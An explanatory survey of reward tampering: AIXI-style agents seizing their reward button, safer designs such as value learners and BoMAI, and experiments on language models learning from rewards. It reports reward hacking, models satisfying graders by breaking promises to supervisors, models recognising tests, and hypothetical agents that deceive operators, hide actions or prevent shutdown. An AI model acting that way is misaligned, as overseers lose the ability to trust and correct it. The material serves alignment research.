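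AIXI can represent death but can still misjudge the risk of it. Suppose it considers two hypotheses that are identical except that the first includes a 1 per cent risk of death in every cycle. After AIXI has survived 100 cycles, the odds in favour of the risky hypothesis fall to 37 per cent of their original value, and after 1,000 cycles to about 0.004 per cent. This happens even if the risk is real, because AIXI can never observe its own death. It may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

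AIXI can have a reason to protect the button without understanding death. If someone disconnects the button for an hour but leaves the agent running, the agent receives a long series of zero rewards. It can learn from them that people may cut off its reward again, and it may try to prevent this. If someone instead switches off the whole computer for an hour and restarts it, the agent's record may contain no sign of the interruption. An agent that learned only from its own record might therefore guard its button more carefully than its power supply.

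## Agents that treat reward as evidence of a goal

AIXI guards its button because its formula counts only rewards. A designer could rewrite the formula so that a press is only evidence about the agent's goal, or keep reward as the goal and limit what the agent can gain by tampering. Researchers have worked out designs of both kinds, and in each the agent needs something besides the presses.

### A value learner next to AIXI

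Dewey's value learner differs from AIXI in a single term. To compare them, let $x_i$ stand for everything the agent receives in cycle $i$, and $h$ for a complete history $a_1x_1 \dots a_mx_m$. Let $\xi(h)$ be the weight that AIXI's mixture gives this history, which is the innermost sum in the AIXI formula. AIXI then chooses

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \big[r_k + \dots + r_m\big]\, \xi(h)$$

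In the same notation, the agent in Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) chooses

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \Big[\sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)\Big]\, \xi(h)$$

Here $U$ is a possible utility function, which assigns a value to every history, and $P(U \mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right one given the history $h$. The agent still receives rewards as inputs, but it no longer adds them up.

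Suppose the agent has shown Anna ten landscapes and she has pressed the button ten times. The agent now assigns probability 0.9 to a utility function that counts the landscapes she sees and 0.1 to one that counts portraits. The first function assigns this history a value of 10 and the second assigns it 0, so the bracket equals 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. If the agent had instead shown her nothing and pressed the button itself ten times, both functions would assign the history a value of 0, and so would the agent. AIXI would count ten rewards in either case.

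This works only if the designer chooses the probabilities $P(U \mid h)$ well. If all the probability goes to the utility function "number of presses received", the value learner is AIXI again. Dewey claims that value learners can learn any utility function, provided people give them an idea of what counts as evidence about it. The presses can't supply this idea, because the agent needs it to interpret them. The idea plays the same role as the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found necessary for telling a person's goals from their mistakes.

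A poor choice of evidence also creates a new kind of tampering. If the agent treats whatever Anna says as evidence of what she wants, no matter how it got her to say it, the agent can talk her into wanting something easy, such as a blank wall. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) establishes conditions under which some agents have a reason to steer their own learning this way, and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem.

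### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, build a value learner whose evidence is an ordinary reward signal. They use "wireheading" to mean reward tampering. The agent takes one action, which leads to a state $s$ of the world. The evaluator looks at the state and responds with its value under the evaluator's true utility function. If the agent has tampered with the channel, the reward $r$ it receives may differ from this response.

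The agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, $B$, predicts what will happen, so $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that reward $r$ arrives in state $s$, including any effect of tampering. The second, $C$, combines a prior $C(u)$ over utility functions with the assumption that an evaluator with utility function $u$ gives the reward $u(s)$, so it predicts the reward the evaluator would give in that state. The designer must ensure that $B$ and $C$ agree whenever the reward channel is working.

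Learning a utility function from the reward does not by itself remove the incentive to tamper. Everitt and Hutter prove that without a further restriction, their agent ranks its actions exactly as a reward maximiser does. After receiving reward $r$ in state $s$, the agent keeps only the utility functions that give $s$ the value $r$, so the utility it expects from an action equals the reward it expects.

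In an example with two utility functions, the agent can show Anna a landscape or a portrait. It assigns probability 2/3 to her liking only landscapes and 1/3 to her liking only portraits. It can also force a reward of 1 into its register.

| What the agent does | Chance that a 1 arrives, by $B$ | Chance that Anna approves, by $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the landscape | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Shows the portrait | 1/3 | 1/3 |
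| Shows the landscape and forces a 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Shows the portrait and forces a 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

Without a restriction, the agent uses the middle column to choose its action, so it tampers. It may even show the portrait. When it receives the forced 1, it rejects the hypothesis that Anna likes only landscapes, because that hypothesis predicts a 0 for a portrait. It is then certain that she likes portraits and that it has just pleased her.

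The mistake is to treat the forced reward as evidence. The agent would receive a forced 1 whatever Anna's taste was, so by Bayes' rule the odds should stay at 2 to 1 in favour of landscapes. An agent that applied the rule correctly would gain nothing from tampering. But to build it, designers would need a correct model of how every possible state changes the signal, and Everitt and Hutter fear that this is too hard in most cases.

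They instead restrict the agent to actions after which its two sets of beliefs agree. For every reward $r$ and every state $s$ that the action might lead to, the agent checks that

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

Only the first two rows of the table pass, and the agent doesn't need to be told which actions count as tampering. Of the two, it chooses to show the landscape, because the landscape is more likely to please Anna.

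The proof takes one step. If the two probabilities agree, the agent's average belief in a utility function after the reward equals its belief beforehand:

$$\sum_r B(r \mid s)\, C(u \mid s, r) = \sum_r C(r \mid s)\, \frac{C(u)\, C(r \mid s, u)}{C(r \mid s)} = C(u)$$

The value of an action therefore reduces to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

This expression no longer contains the reward, so the agent can't raise its value by changing the reward, but it can still learn. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to open the door shouldn't change how likely you think the fridge is to contain milk, but seeing the milk should. Tampering would be like opening the door while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

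They also tested the idea on a small model with 20 states, one for each combination of five situations and four conditions of the reward channel. The channel could work properly, reverse the sign of the reward, or be stuck at either the lowest value, −3, or the highest, 3. The agent considered ten utility functions. A reward maximiser always chose a state with the channel stuck at 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent could take only actions that led to states with a working channel.

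### Where value reinforcement learning may fail

How well the restriction works depends on the prior $C(u)$. To find a prior that agrees with $B$, Everitt and Hutter suggest using a few states in which the designers are sure nobody has tampered. The number of such states must be at least the number of utility functions divided by the number of possible rewards. In their experiment, with ten utility functions and seven rewards, two well-chosen states were enough. A button has only two possible rewards, so 1,000 possible utility functions would require at least 500 such states.

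Some tampering can also pass the check. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that Anna likes landscapes and that she likes portraits. It then expects a 1 half of the time, whichever picture it shows. If it rewires the button so that a press produces a 0 and no press produces a 1, it still expects a 1 half of the time, but it would then learn the opposite of her taste. Everitt and Hutter accept that such accidents are possible, but argue that tampering usually takes deliberate effort, which the agent has no incentive to make. The restriction also doesn't stop somebody else from tampering with the channel.

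A more serious gap is that one of the utility functions may assign value to the reward signal, whatever caused it. This is another form of the signal hypothesis from Anna's button, and again no reward can refute it. An agent that gives it much weight may tamper even if it obeys the restriction. Everitt and Hutter prove that the problem disappears if all the utility functions ignore the condition of the reward channel, and that it stays small if they nearly do. But the designer has to choose utility functions with this property.

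The main theorem also covers only one action followed by one reward. Over a longer life, an agent that always maximised its current estimate of the utility function would change its goal each time it revised that estimate, so it would have a reason to prevent itself from learning later. *Value learners and wireheading*, an online discussion of Dewey's proposal, illustrates this with a hedonist who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan due after that. A year later, the repayment falls within the three years the hedonist then cares about. The hedonist could foresee this when borrowing, and would have wanted to make sure that the money was spent as planned.

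Everitt and Hutter try to avoid this conflict by having the agent judge an outcome using the beliefs it will hold after the reward arrives. They leave the extension to many cycles open. They expect a similar restriction to work for agents that learn from a person's actions or advice, since these agents can also gain by manipulating their evidence.

### Feedback about somewhere else

The household robot whose sensor short-circuited in the shower could learn about the reward for standing there only while it was there, so it had no way to discover its mistake. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can learn about the reward of another. In state $s$, the agent receives a randomly chosen state $s'$ and the reward that $s'$ appears to have from $s$, which may be blank.

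The smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state gives false reports.

| Kind of feedback | Reports in state 1 | Reports in state 2 | Possible true rewards of states 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1 |
| Decoupled | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | 0 and 1 |

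With ordinary feedback, either report could be false, but with decoupled feedback, the shared report could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, which the agent knows is impossible.

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version. If at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can recover a state's true reward from a report received in a state known to be safe, or by majority vote over reports received in more than $2q$ different states. If the shower is the robot's only corrupt state, reports about it from the kitchen, the hall and the study are enough.

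The agent has to be able to travel between all states, and the proof gives a limit on how long this exploration takes. Let $|S|$ be the number of states, $|A|$ the number of actions, and $D$ the longest average travel time between two states by the best route. The expected number of cycles is at most

$$4D\,|A|^{2D}\,|S|^3$$

For ten states, two actions and an average travel time of up to three cycles, this is 768,000. The proof assumes the agent moves at random, so a more systematic explorer should need far fewer. Once an agent knows the true rewards, it can reduce its average loss to zero in the long run by maximising them. AIXI would not benefit in the same way, because it could stay in the shower to collect the 1s even with evidence from every other room that the shower is worthless.

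The vote works because the theorem assumes that false reports depend on where the agent is. This is plausible for a broken sensor, but not for a mistake that the evaluator makes everywhere. If Anna overrates pictures in gilded frames, the reports from all the rooms agree, and the agent accepts her mistake. If every state might be corrupt in a consistent way, the impossibility theorem for corrupt rewards still applies.

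People already give decoupled feedback. Someone who avoids a room shows an observer that they expect something worse inside than outside. News stories and novels describe what people think of events far from the reader, so the library that helped an agent understand Anna's taste is also a source of this feedback. A person can also occasionally give a careful evaluation of a situation. Everitt and colleagues consider stories and careful evaluations the safest sources, though an agent might find a place where it hears only stories that praise it.

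A press of the reward button doesn't identify the state it refers to. Anna could encode the state in her presses, using ten cycles to identify one of about 1,000 states and an eleventh to give her verdict on it. The agent would have to know the code and treat the presses as a message instead of as reward to collect.

### Writing the utility function by hand

A designer who knows the goal can build an agent without a reward button. Bill Hibbard proposed agents that apply a fixed utility function to their own model of the state of the world. A chess agent of this kind assigns 1 to a won position and −1 to a lost one. It gains nothing by changing a reward signal, because its formula does not contain one. Everitt and Hutter find this argument convincing, provided that the utility function does not depend on the condition of the channel.

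But somebody has to write the function, which is easy for chess and hard for "make humans happy". It is harder still if the agent represents the world in a neural network that its designers can't interpret. Hibbard (2014) later developed self-modelling agents, which, unlike AIXI, learn a model of their own calculations of future value. A self-modelling agent can account for its own limits and possible changes to itself, but it too must be given some measure of value.

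The function's input also matters. In a 2012 post, *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, Alex Mennen considers a utility function that depends on the agent's observations and actions. An agent could satisfy it with false observations, as with Ring and Orseau's delusion box. The function could penalize actions that look like tampering, but the agent would exploit any kind of tampering it failed to cover. Mennen therefore proposes a function of the agent's actions and the program that runs the world. For Anna's agent, such a function would have to identify Anna and her pictures inside any program that might describe her room, however that program represented them.

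Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, show how to compare a human's goals with those of an agent that values histories. People care about the state of the world, but the agent knows only its history of actions and inputs. Everitt and Hutter therefore value a history at the average value of the worlds that could have produced it. If a history leaves it equally likely that Anna owns an original worth 1 to her or a copy worth 0, the history's value to the agent is 0.5. Even a perfectly chosen function of histories has to give both cases the same value.

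Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, generalise AIXI to maximise any continuous utility function over histories. Continuity means, roughly, that events in the very distant future can make only a small difference to utility. They prove that a best policy exists under this condition. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, if a prize is worth $1 - 1/t$ when the agent claims it in cycle $t$, the agent can always do better by waiting another cycle, but it never gets the prize if it waits forever.

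Anyone who uses a general utility function must also decide how to treat programs that stop printing inputs. Because of these programs, AIXI's probabilities for the next input can add up to less than one. Martin and colleagues interpreted the shortfall as AIXI's chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this interpretation. They suggest that the shortfall may instead represent ignorance about what comes next, and examine an agent that always assumes the worst possible continuation.

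For a reward button, the two interpretations give the same values, because the worst continuation is a series of 0s. The values can differ if 0 is not a possible reward. In an example by Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 always brings a reward of 1. Action 2 brings a reward of 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$.

| Policy | Value if the shortfall means death | Value if it means ignorance |
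|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

If the shortfall means death, the agent should choose action 1. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still brings a reward of 1 in every cycle, so the agent should choose action 2.

The ignorance interpretation has a technical advantage. If a program can approximate both the utility function and the environment from below, the resulting value can be approximated from below too. This can fail under the death interpretation when rewards are negative. Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and note that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. Their framework allows almost any goal, including maximizing the number of button presses, so it doesn't determine where a good utility function should come from.

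### A reward maximiser in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) keeps reward as the goal. Its agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. In each cycle, the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of cycles, and the agent tries to maximise only the current episode's reward. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends.

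The agent cannot affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all the reward it is designed to maximize. Even if it could work out how to take over the world, doing so would not increase that reward. AIXI, in contrast, would count the reward from every later button press that a takeover secured.

The argument requires the agent to have correct beliefs about the room. The agent might believe that its reward depends on something outside, and this false model could predict rewards in ordinary episodes just as well as the correct one. Cohen and colleagues therefore use a prior that penalises models for the memory they need. They assume, roughly, that tracking the outside world in this way takes more memory than representing the room correctly. They also examine this assumption empirically in the 2021 journal version.

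Given the assumption, they show that the agent probably learns that acting on the outside world has no effect on its reward. The agent is then "unambitious in the limit", meaning that from some episode onwards it has no incentive to seek power outside the room. The result doesn't identify that episode, so an evaluator can't tell from a long record of peaceful behavior that the agent has reached it.

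BoMAI also needs a second person, a human mentor, who controls some of the episodes. As in the mentor-led exploration described earlier, the probability that BoMAI hands over control depends on how much it expects to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum. The number of handovers may still grow without limit, though very slowly. If the probability in episode $i$ were $1/i$, for example, the squares would add up to about 1.64, and the mentor would control about 14 of the first million episodes.

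Cohen and colleagues also prove that the agent eventually earns at least about as much reward as the mentor would. The proof requires the true environment and the mentor's true policy to be among the agent's hypotheses, so the agent, like AIXI, is impossible to run. They conjecture that it would do far better than the mentor, because it would learn everything its observations contain. If they are right, an operator who supplied enough data about cancer might receive proposals for treatments the mentor could never have found.

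When BoMAI controls an episode itself, it plans with only its most probable model. It therefore has no reason to test whether another model is right, which was AIXI's reason for putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera. But the operator is still in the room, and an agent that could frighten or deceive the operator into typing a 1 would earn more reward within the episode. The result about outside power doesn't rule this out.

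The short episodes also limit what the agent can learn from its rewards. Anna would have to judge a picture before she left the room. BoMAI could learn to show her pictures she approves of that afternoon, but its rewards wouldn't depend on whether she still enjoyed them ten years later.

### Assuming the worst

In 2020, Cohen and Hutter described a pessimistic agent that doesn't need a sealed room. The agent considers its most probable models of the world, adding models until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. For each policy, it calculates the expected reward under each of these models and judges the policy by the lowest result.

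Suppose an agent earns a reward in half of all cycles by doing its task. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to a model in which seizing the button brings a reward in every cycle, and 0.4 to one in which people notice the attempt and end all reward. An agent that averages the two models expects 0.6 per cycle from seizing the button, so it tries. A pessimistic agent that considers both models expects 0 from seizing the button, so it keeps working. But if the pessimistic agent only had to consider enough models to cover half of its belief, it would consider just the first one and seize the button.

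Such an agent is rarely willing to try anything new, so it can hand control to a mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that it eventually gets at least about as much reward as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. They also prove that, given an assumption about its models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably never cause an event of a kind that has not happened before. Designers therefore don't have to list the disasters they want to avoid. However, if a mentor once showed the agent how to press its own button, this guarantee would no longer rule out the agent doing so.

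### What the designs add to the presses

A reward-only agent starts without any of the additions in the table below. It could not get them from button presses alone, because each one either determines how the agent should interpret a press or gives it access to people and facts that a press does not convey.

| Design | What it maximises | What it needs besides the presses |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Total reward received | Nothing |
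| Dewey's value learner | Expected value under an uncertain utility function | A rule for what counts as evidence about the utility function |
| Value reinforcement learning | The same, using only actions that pass the consistency check | A prior over utility functions, a view of the world's state, and some states known to be free of tampering |
| Decoupled feedback | Estimated true reward | Labelled reports from several places, and a limit on how many are corrupt |
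| Universal agent with a general utility function | A fixed utility function | The function itself |
| BoMAI | Reward in the current episode | A sealed room, an operator, a mentor, and a prior that penalises memory |
| Pessimistic agent | Expected reward under the worst of its likely models | A mentor, and a choice of how pessimistic to be |

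## What present AI systems learn from reward

Nobody can run AIXI, but companies routinely train language models with rewards. These models differ from AIXI in several ways. AIXI checks every possible program against its record, while a language model, which is a neural network, does a limited amount of computation for each token. AIXI's prior depends only on program length, while a language model has learned from a huge amount of human text before its first reward. AIXI also receives each reward as an input and uses it to predict later rewards. In ordinary training, a language model doesn't receive the reward as input. A separate program uses the reward to adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

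In one of the simplest methods, called REINFORCE, the adjustment is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a$ after history $h$, $r$ is the reward, and $\alpha$ is the step size. A reward of 1 makes the action more likely in similar situations, and a reward of 0 leaves the weights unchanged. The formula contains no prediction of future reward, so we can't use the theory of AIXI to predict what such a system will learn to pursue.

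Experiments can help show what a system has learned from reward. The reward usually comes from a grader, which may be a person, a set of tests or another model. A system has learned the task if it does what its developers intended. It has learned the grader if it does what it predicts the grader will accept, even where the developers want something else. It may have learned neither, because its results can improve for reasons unrelated to which behavior is rewarded.

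### Turner's argument

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing the rubbish and the bin at that moment, so the press strengthens habits such as picking up rubbish it sees. Later the robot may work out that the button changes its weights. Turner argues that it still has no reason to press the button, because no earlier press strengthened a desire for such changes. Pressing it would also make the robot care less about rubbish, so the robot might avoid the button to protect that interest.

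Turner also argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, as in the dog-breeder example. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

Some critics reply that the essay conflates the training algorithm with the trained system. The algorithm optimizes for higher reward, whatever the trained system's goals are. Others point out that an agent that plans by predicting reward clearly does aim at reward. Turner accepts this for AIXI, which he expects to kill its users and keep rewarding itself forever, but he doubts that training real systems leads to anything like AIXI.

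Language models pose a harder problem for Turner's argument because they have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. If a model reasons about what the grader will check and then succeeds, the reward can strengthen that reasoning. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed what pretraining changes. He also conceded that training on many different tasks might favour thoughts about reward, because they help across tasks, while a habit of picking up rubbish helps only with tasks that involve rubbish.

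### Learning from scores within a conversation

A language model can also receive rewards as text, with its weights left unchanged. This is closer to AIXI's situation, because the model chooses its next action based on a record of its past actions and rewards. But it also gets a written description of the task, so it is not a reward-only agent.

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, tested this on the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4.1 had 50 attempts at each of 100 problems. Before each attempt, it saw all its earlier attempts with their scores, and an instruction either to try something different or to build on the best attempt so far. It solved 90 per cent of the problems at least once. With 50 independent attempts it solved 49 per cent, and with a single attempt it solved 6 per cent.

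GPT-4.1 itself scored each step of this game from 0 to 3, so the model received no new information about what the evaluator wanted, although it made better use of what it already knew. Another test by Song and colleagues addresses this by having a model write the abstracts of research papers published after its training data ended and scoring it on how much of the real abstract it reproduced. The score kept rising over 200 attempts, while choosing the best of many independent attempts soon stopped helping. Both results support "learns the task", and the second is better evidence that the rewards themselves taught the model something. Neither can distinguish learning the task from learning to satisfy the grader, because the researchers asked for a higher score.

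An earlier paper, *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024), tested models on sorting customers' questions to a bank into 77 categories. After each answer, the model was told only whether that answer was right. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, rose from 6.2 to 72.2 per cent. With the feedback removed or reversed, accuracy barely improved.

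This too supports "learns the task", but a program outside the model discarded the wrong answers and showed the model a random selection of the right ones, so the model could learn by following correct examples. When the model saw all its answers, right and wrong, the simplest version of the method did not work. Monea and colleagues conclude that models are poor at learning from their mistakes. Judging by the button calculations, another part of the explanation may be that a wrong answer rules out only one of 77 categories.

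### Are the scores doing the work?

The most recent test casts doubt on whether models learn much from the scores. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave a 9-billion-parameter model a record of its earlier attempts at a task, with scores that were true, reversed, random or left out. The tasks came from two programming benchmarks and from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments that Song and colleagues also used. The model did better with any of these records than with none, and it improved at almost the same rate in all four conditions. AIXI, by contrast, would learn to write bad programs if it consistently received high rewards for them.

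In a second test, six models saw five earlier attempts at each problem, with only the scores varying between true, random and reversed. In 213 of the 360 combinations of model and problem, the model did no better than it did without seeing the attempts. In another 133 it improved, but not more with true scores than with both other kinds. Only the remaining 14 showed an advantage for true scores over both random and reversed ones. This count may understate the effect of the scores, because a model that did equally well with true and false scores was counted among the 133 even if it understood the scores perfectly.

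A third test measured how often the model copied its earlier attempts. When it could see ten stored attempts, 34.3 per cent of its programs matched one of them, compared with 16.3 per cent when it could not. The scores had some influence, as the model repeated the best attempt in 3.0 per cent of cases when that attempt had its true score and in 1.6 per cent when the score was reversed. But moving the best attempt to the end of the record raised the rate from 3.0 to 13.2 per cent. Kwon and colleagues estimate that adding a score to an unscored attempt has about 14 per cent of the effect of showing the attempt at all. The difference between a true and a reversed score on the worst attempt is about twice as large as the effect of adding a score.

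These results support neither "learns the task" nor "learns the grader". They conflict with those of Monea and colleagues, but differences between the tasks may explain much of the conflict. A model can usually tell whether a program looks correct, so it can judge an old attempt without a score. It has less basis for guessing how a bank divides questions into 77 categories. The disagreement with Song and colleagues is harder to explain, because they found that removing the rewards reduced performance. Larger models may use scores better, and Kwon and colleagues tested no model that they knew had more than 100 billion parameters.

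### When words outweigh rewards

Knowledge from human text can also stop a model from learning what earns reward. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) had models choose repeatedly among three named options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. The names were not a reliable guide to the rewards. They measured regret on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst).

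| Names of the options | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| "Highest" for the best option, "Lowest" for the worst | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| "Highest" for the worst option, "Lowest" for the best | 0.79 | 0.27 |

UCB1, a standard algorithm that ignores names, had a regret of 0.15. When the options were named with random strings, both models did about as well as UCB1. But when the worst option was named "Highest", Qwen3-32B mostly kept choosing it and failed to discover the better ones.

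The behaviour resembles that of the agent that printed A for the rest of its life. A model that gets a reward of 25 can't tell that this is low unless it knows the rewards for the other options. Austin and colleagues found that models explored much more when the rewards were negative, even though the differences between the options were the same. They suggest that models learn from human text what counts as a good score. For AIXI, adding the same constant to every reward over a fixed lifetime would not change which actions are best. This experiment, too, is not evidence that models learn the task or that they learn the grader. Prior knowledge that points to the wrong goal can make many presses of the reward button useless, even though a few are enough when it points to the right one.

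### Training on random rewards

Changing the weights raises a different problem, because the model may improve even if the rewards contain no information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* tested this on arithmetic problems with OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model. In one experiment, the researchers kept the instruction to solve a maths problem but replaced the question with random tokens, and rewarded the model's responses at random. In the best of 32 runs, its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never rose above 23 per cent.

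With the simple update rule above, random rewards have no effect on average. If the reward does not depend on the action, the average adjustment is proportional to

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h) = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. But a single run contains a limited number of random adjustments, which need not cancel out. Some runs will happen to strengthen useful habits, such as working through a problem step by step. The training methods used for language models are more complicated, and researchers disagree about whether they also favour behaviour that was already likely.

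The starting model matters too. In another experiment, two versions of OLMo-2 trained on the same responses with the same random rewards. The later version had also begun training on a selection of high-quality and task-focused texts. When both trained on responses written by the later version, the later version gained 13.7 percentage points on average over 16 runs, and the earlier version gained 2.9. Part of the later version's gain may be due to its starting score of 13.5 per cent, which left far more room to rise than to fall.

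AIXI would learn from such rewards that its actions did not affect them, and it would not get better at arithmetic. The experiments support neither "learns the task" nor "learns the grader". They show that a higher score after reward training is weak evidence that the rewards taught the model the task, so researchers need to compare the result with training on rewards that contain no information.

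### Learning what the grader accepts

To distinguish a model that has learned to do the task from one that has learned to satisfy the grader, researchers need a case where the two conflict. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, created such cases in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task.

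The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. A version from late in the run broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if the documents had taught it that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent of the time if they had taught it that the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40 and 24 per cent. A model that followed the leadership's wishes should have broken its promise more often when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

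The documents may have influenced the models in other ways. Both sets reduced promise-breaking in the earlier version, probably because they mentioned honesty so often. But this affected both copies, so it can't easily explain the difference between them. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use double quotes. Averaged over 14 tests, the models sided with the grader against users and developers more as training went on. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, the models' choices changed much less.

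This is the clearest evidence for "learns the grader", but it concerns the grader's verdict rather than the number in a register. In the example of Anna's paintings, the model acts like an agent that shows her whatever will make her press the button, even if it knows that she wants something else. It has not tried to tamper with the button's signal, so Turner's claim that trained systems won't primarily value the reward signal itself could still be true. We also can't tell from the experiment whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights.

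Teaching a model to exploit its tests strengthens this tendency. When Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat, the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. They also cite a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic as evidence that models trained to exploit graders misbehave more in situations unlike their training. They think such models treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task, which again supports "learns the grader". Inoculation prompting partly remedies this by bringing the developers' instructions during training closer to the behaviour that training rewards.

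### Models that reason about their graders

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of that reasoning is about how their work will be graded. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) call this metagaming in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. OpenAI reports that metagaming increased during some of the capabilities training of o3 and newer models, in games as well as in tests of ability and alignment. A reply to a reader of the paper adds that models often think about what a grader might check even when they are only fixing bugs.

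In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asks a model for an odd number, but the model also sees a note that the grader rewards even ones, and it decides to satisfy the grader. The researchers chose this example because it was striking, but in their tests the two o3 versions mentioned graders in 30 to 32 per cent of their written reasoning and acted to satisfy the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of cases. The written reasoning therefore does not reveal every such action.

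These observations only weakly support "learns the grader". Someone fixing a bug may think about hidden tests because passing them is a sensible way to check the repair. The reply about bug-fixing also leaves open whether models reason about graders as a means to another goal. In the discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, one participant doubts that Claude Opus pursues even a poor judge's approval, and suggests that it acts on something more like an overpowering urge. Another responds with the experiment on o3, which is a better kind of evidence because it changes what a model believes about the grader and measures what the model then does.

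Even that method may stop working as models improve. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.5 recognised that a conflict between the user and the grader was a test, and wrote the code in the style the user preferred. It may have sided with the user because it thought the real grader would reward that choice.

### Rewards that adapt to the user

The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton expect future systems to learn mainly from their own experience instead of human text. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they suggest that a neural network could set the reward to suit each user. It might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken for someone who wants to get fitter, or use exam results for someone learning Spanish. Users would also report how satisfied they were, which would correct the network when it rewarded the wrong things.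 A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning from measurements.

This would avoid the narrowness of a reward button, since an agent can receive thousands of measurements between two reports from the user. Steven Byrnes, who also wrote the reward-button proposal discussed earlier, agrees that such agents are likely. But in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he argues that Silver and Sutton have no workable way to make the agents care about people.

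One of Byrnes's objections is that an agent can improve the measurements without giving the user what they want. An agent rewarded for steps could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. Silver and Sutton could answer that the user would report being dissatisfied, and the network would stop rewarding such behavior. Byrnes accepts that people can fix today's systems by watching what they do and changing the reward. He expects this to fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction, because the agent could hide its actions or prevent people from switching it off. The satisfaction report is also part of the reward channel, so an agent could try to influence it, as Anna's agent might influence her button presses.

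Byrnes's other objection applies even if the reward is right. The agent chooses between plans using a learned estimate of their value, which may be wrong about plans it has never tried. Training can correct the estimate after the agent has acted, but this is too late if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its reward. He compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. They forgo a reward because of values they have already learned, which is good for them but would worry someone who had designed the reward.

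Byrnes thinks present language models are a misleading guide to agents that learn mostly from reward. Language models often behave decently because they learned to imitate human text, and these agents would lack that influence. Byrnes is arguing about future systems, and Silver and Sutton's proposal is only a sketch, so neither is direct evidence of what AI systems learn from reward. The o3 results fit his expectation that more reward training brings more of the behaviour he fears. But they come from language models that had not yet had safety training, and they don't show how an agent not trained on human text would behave.
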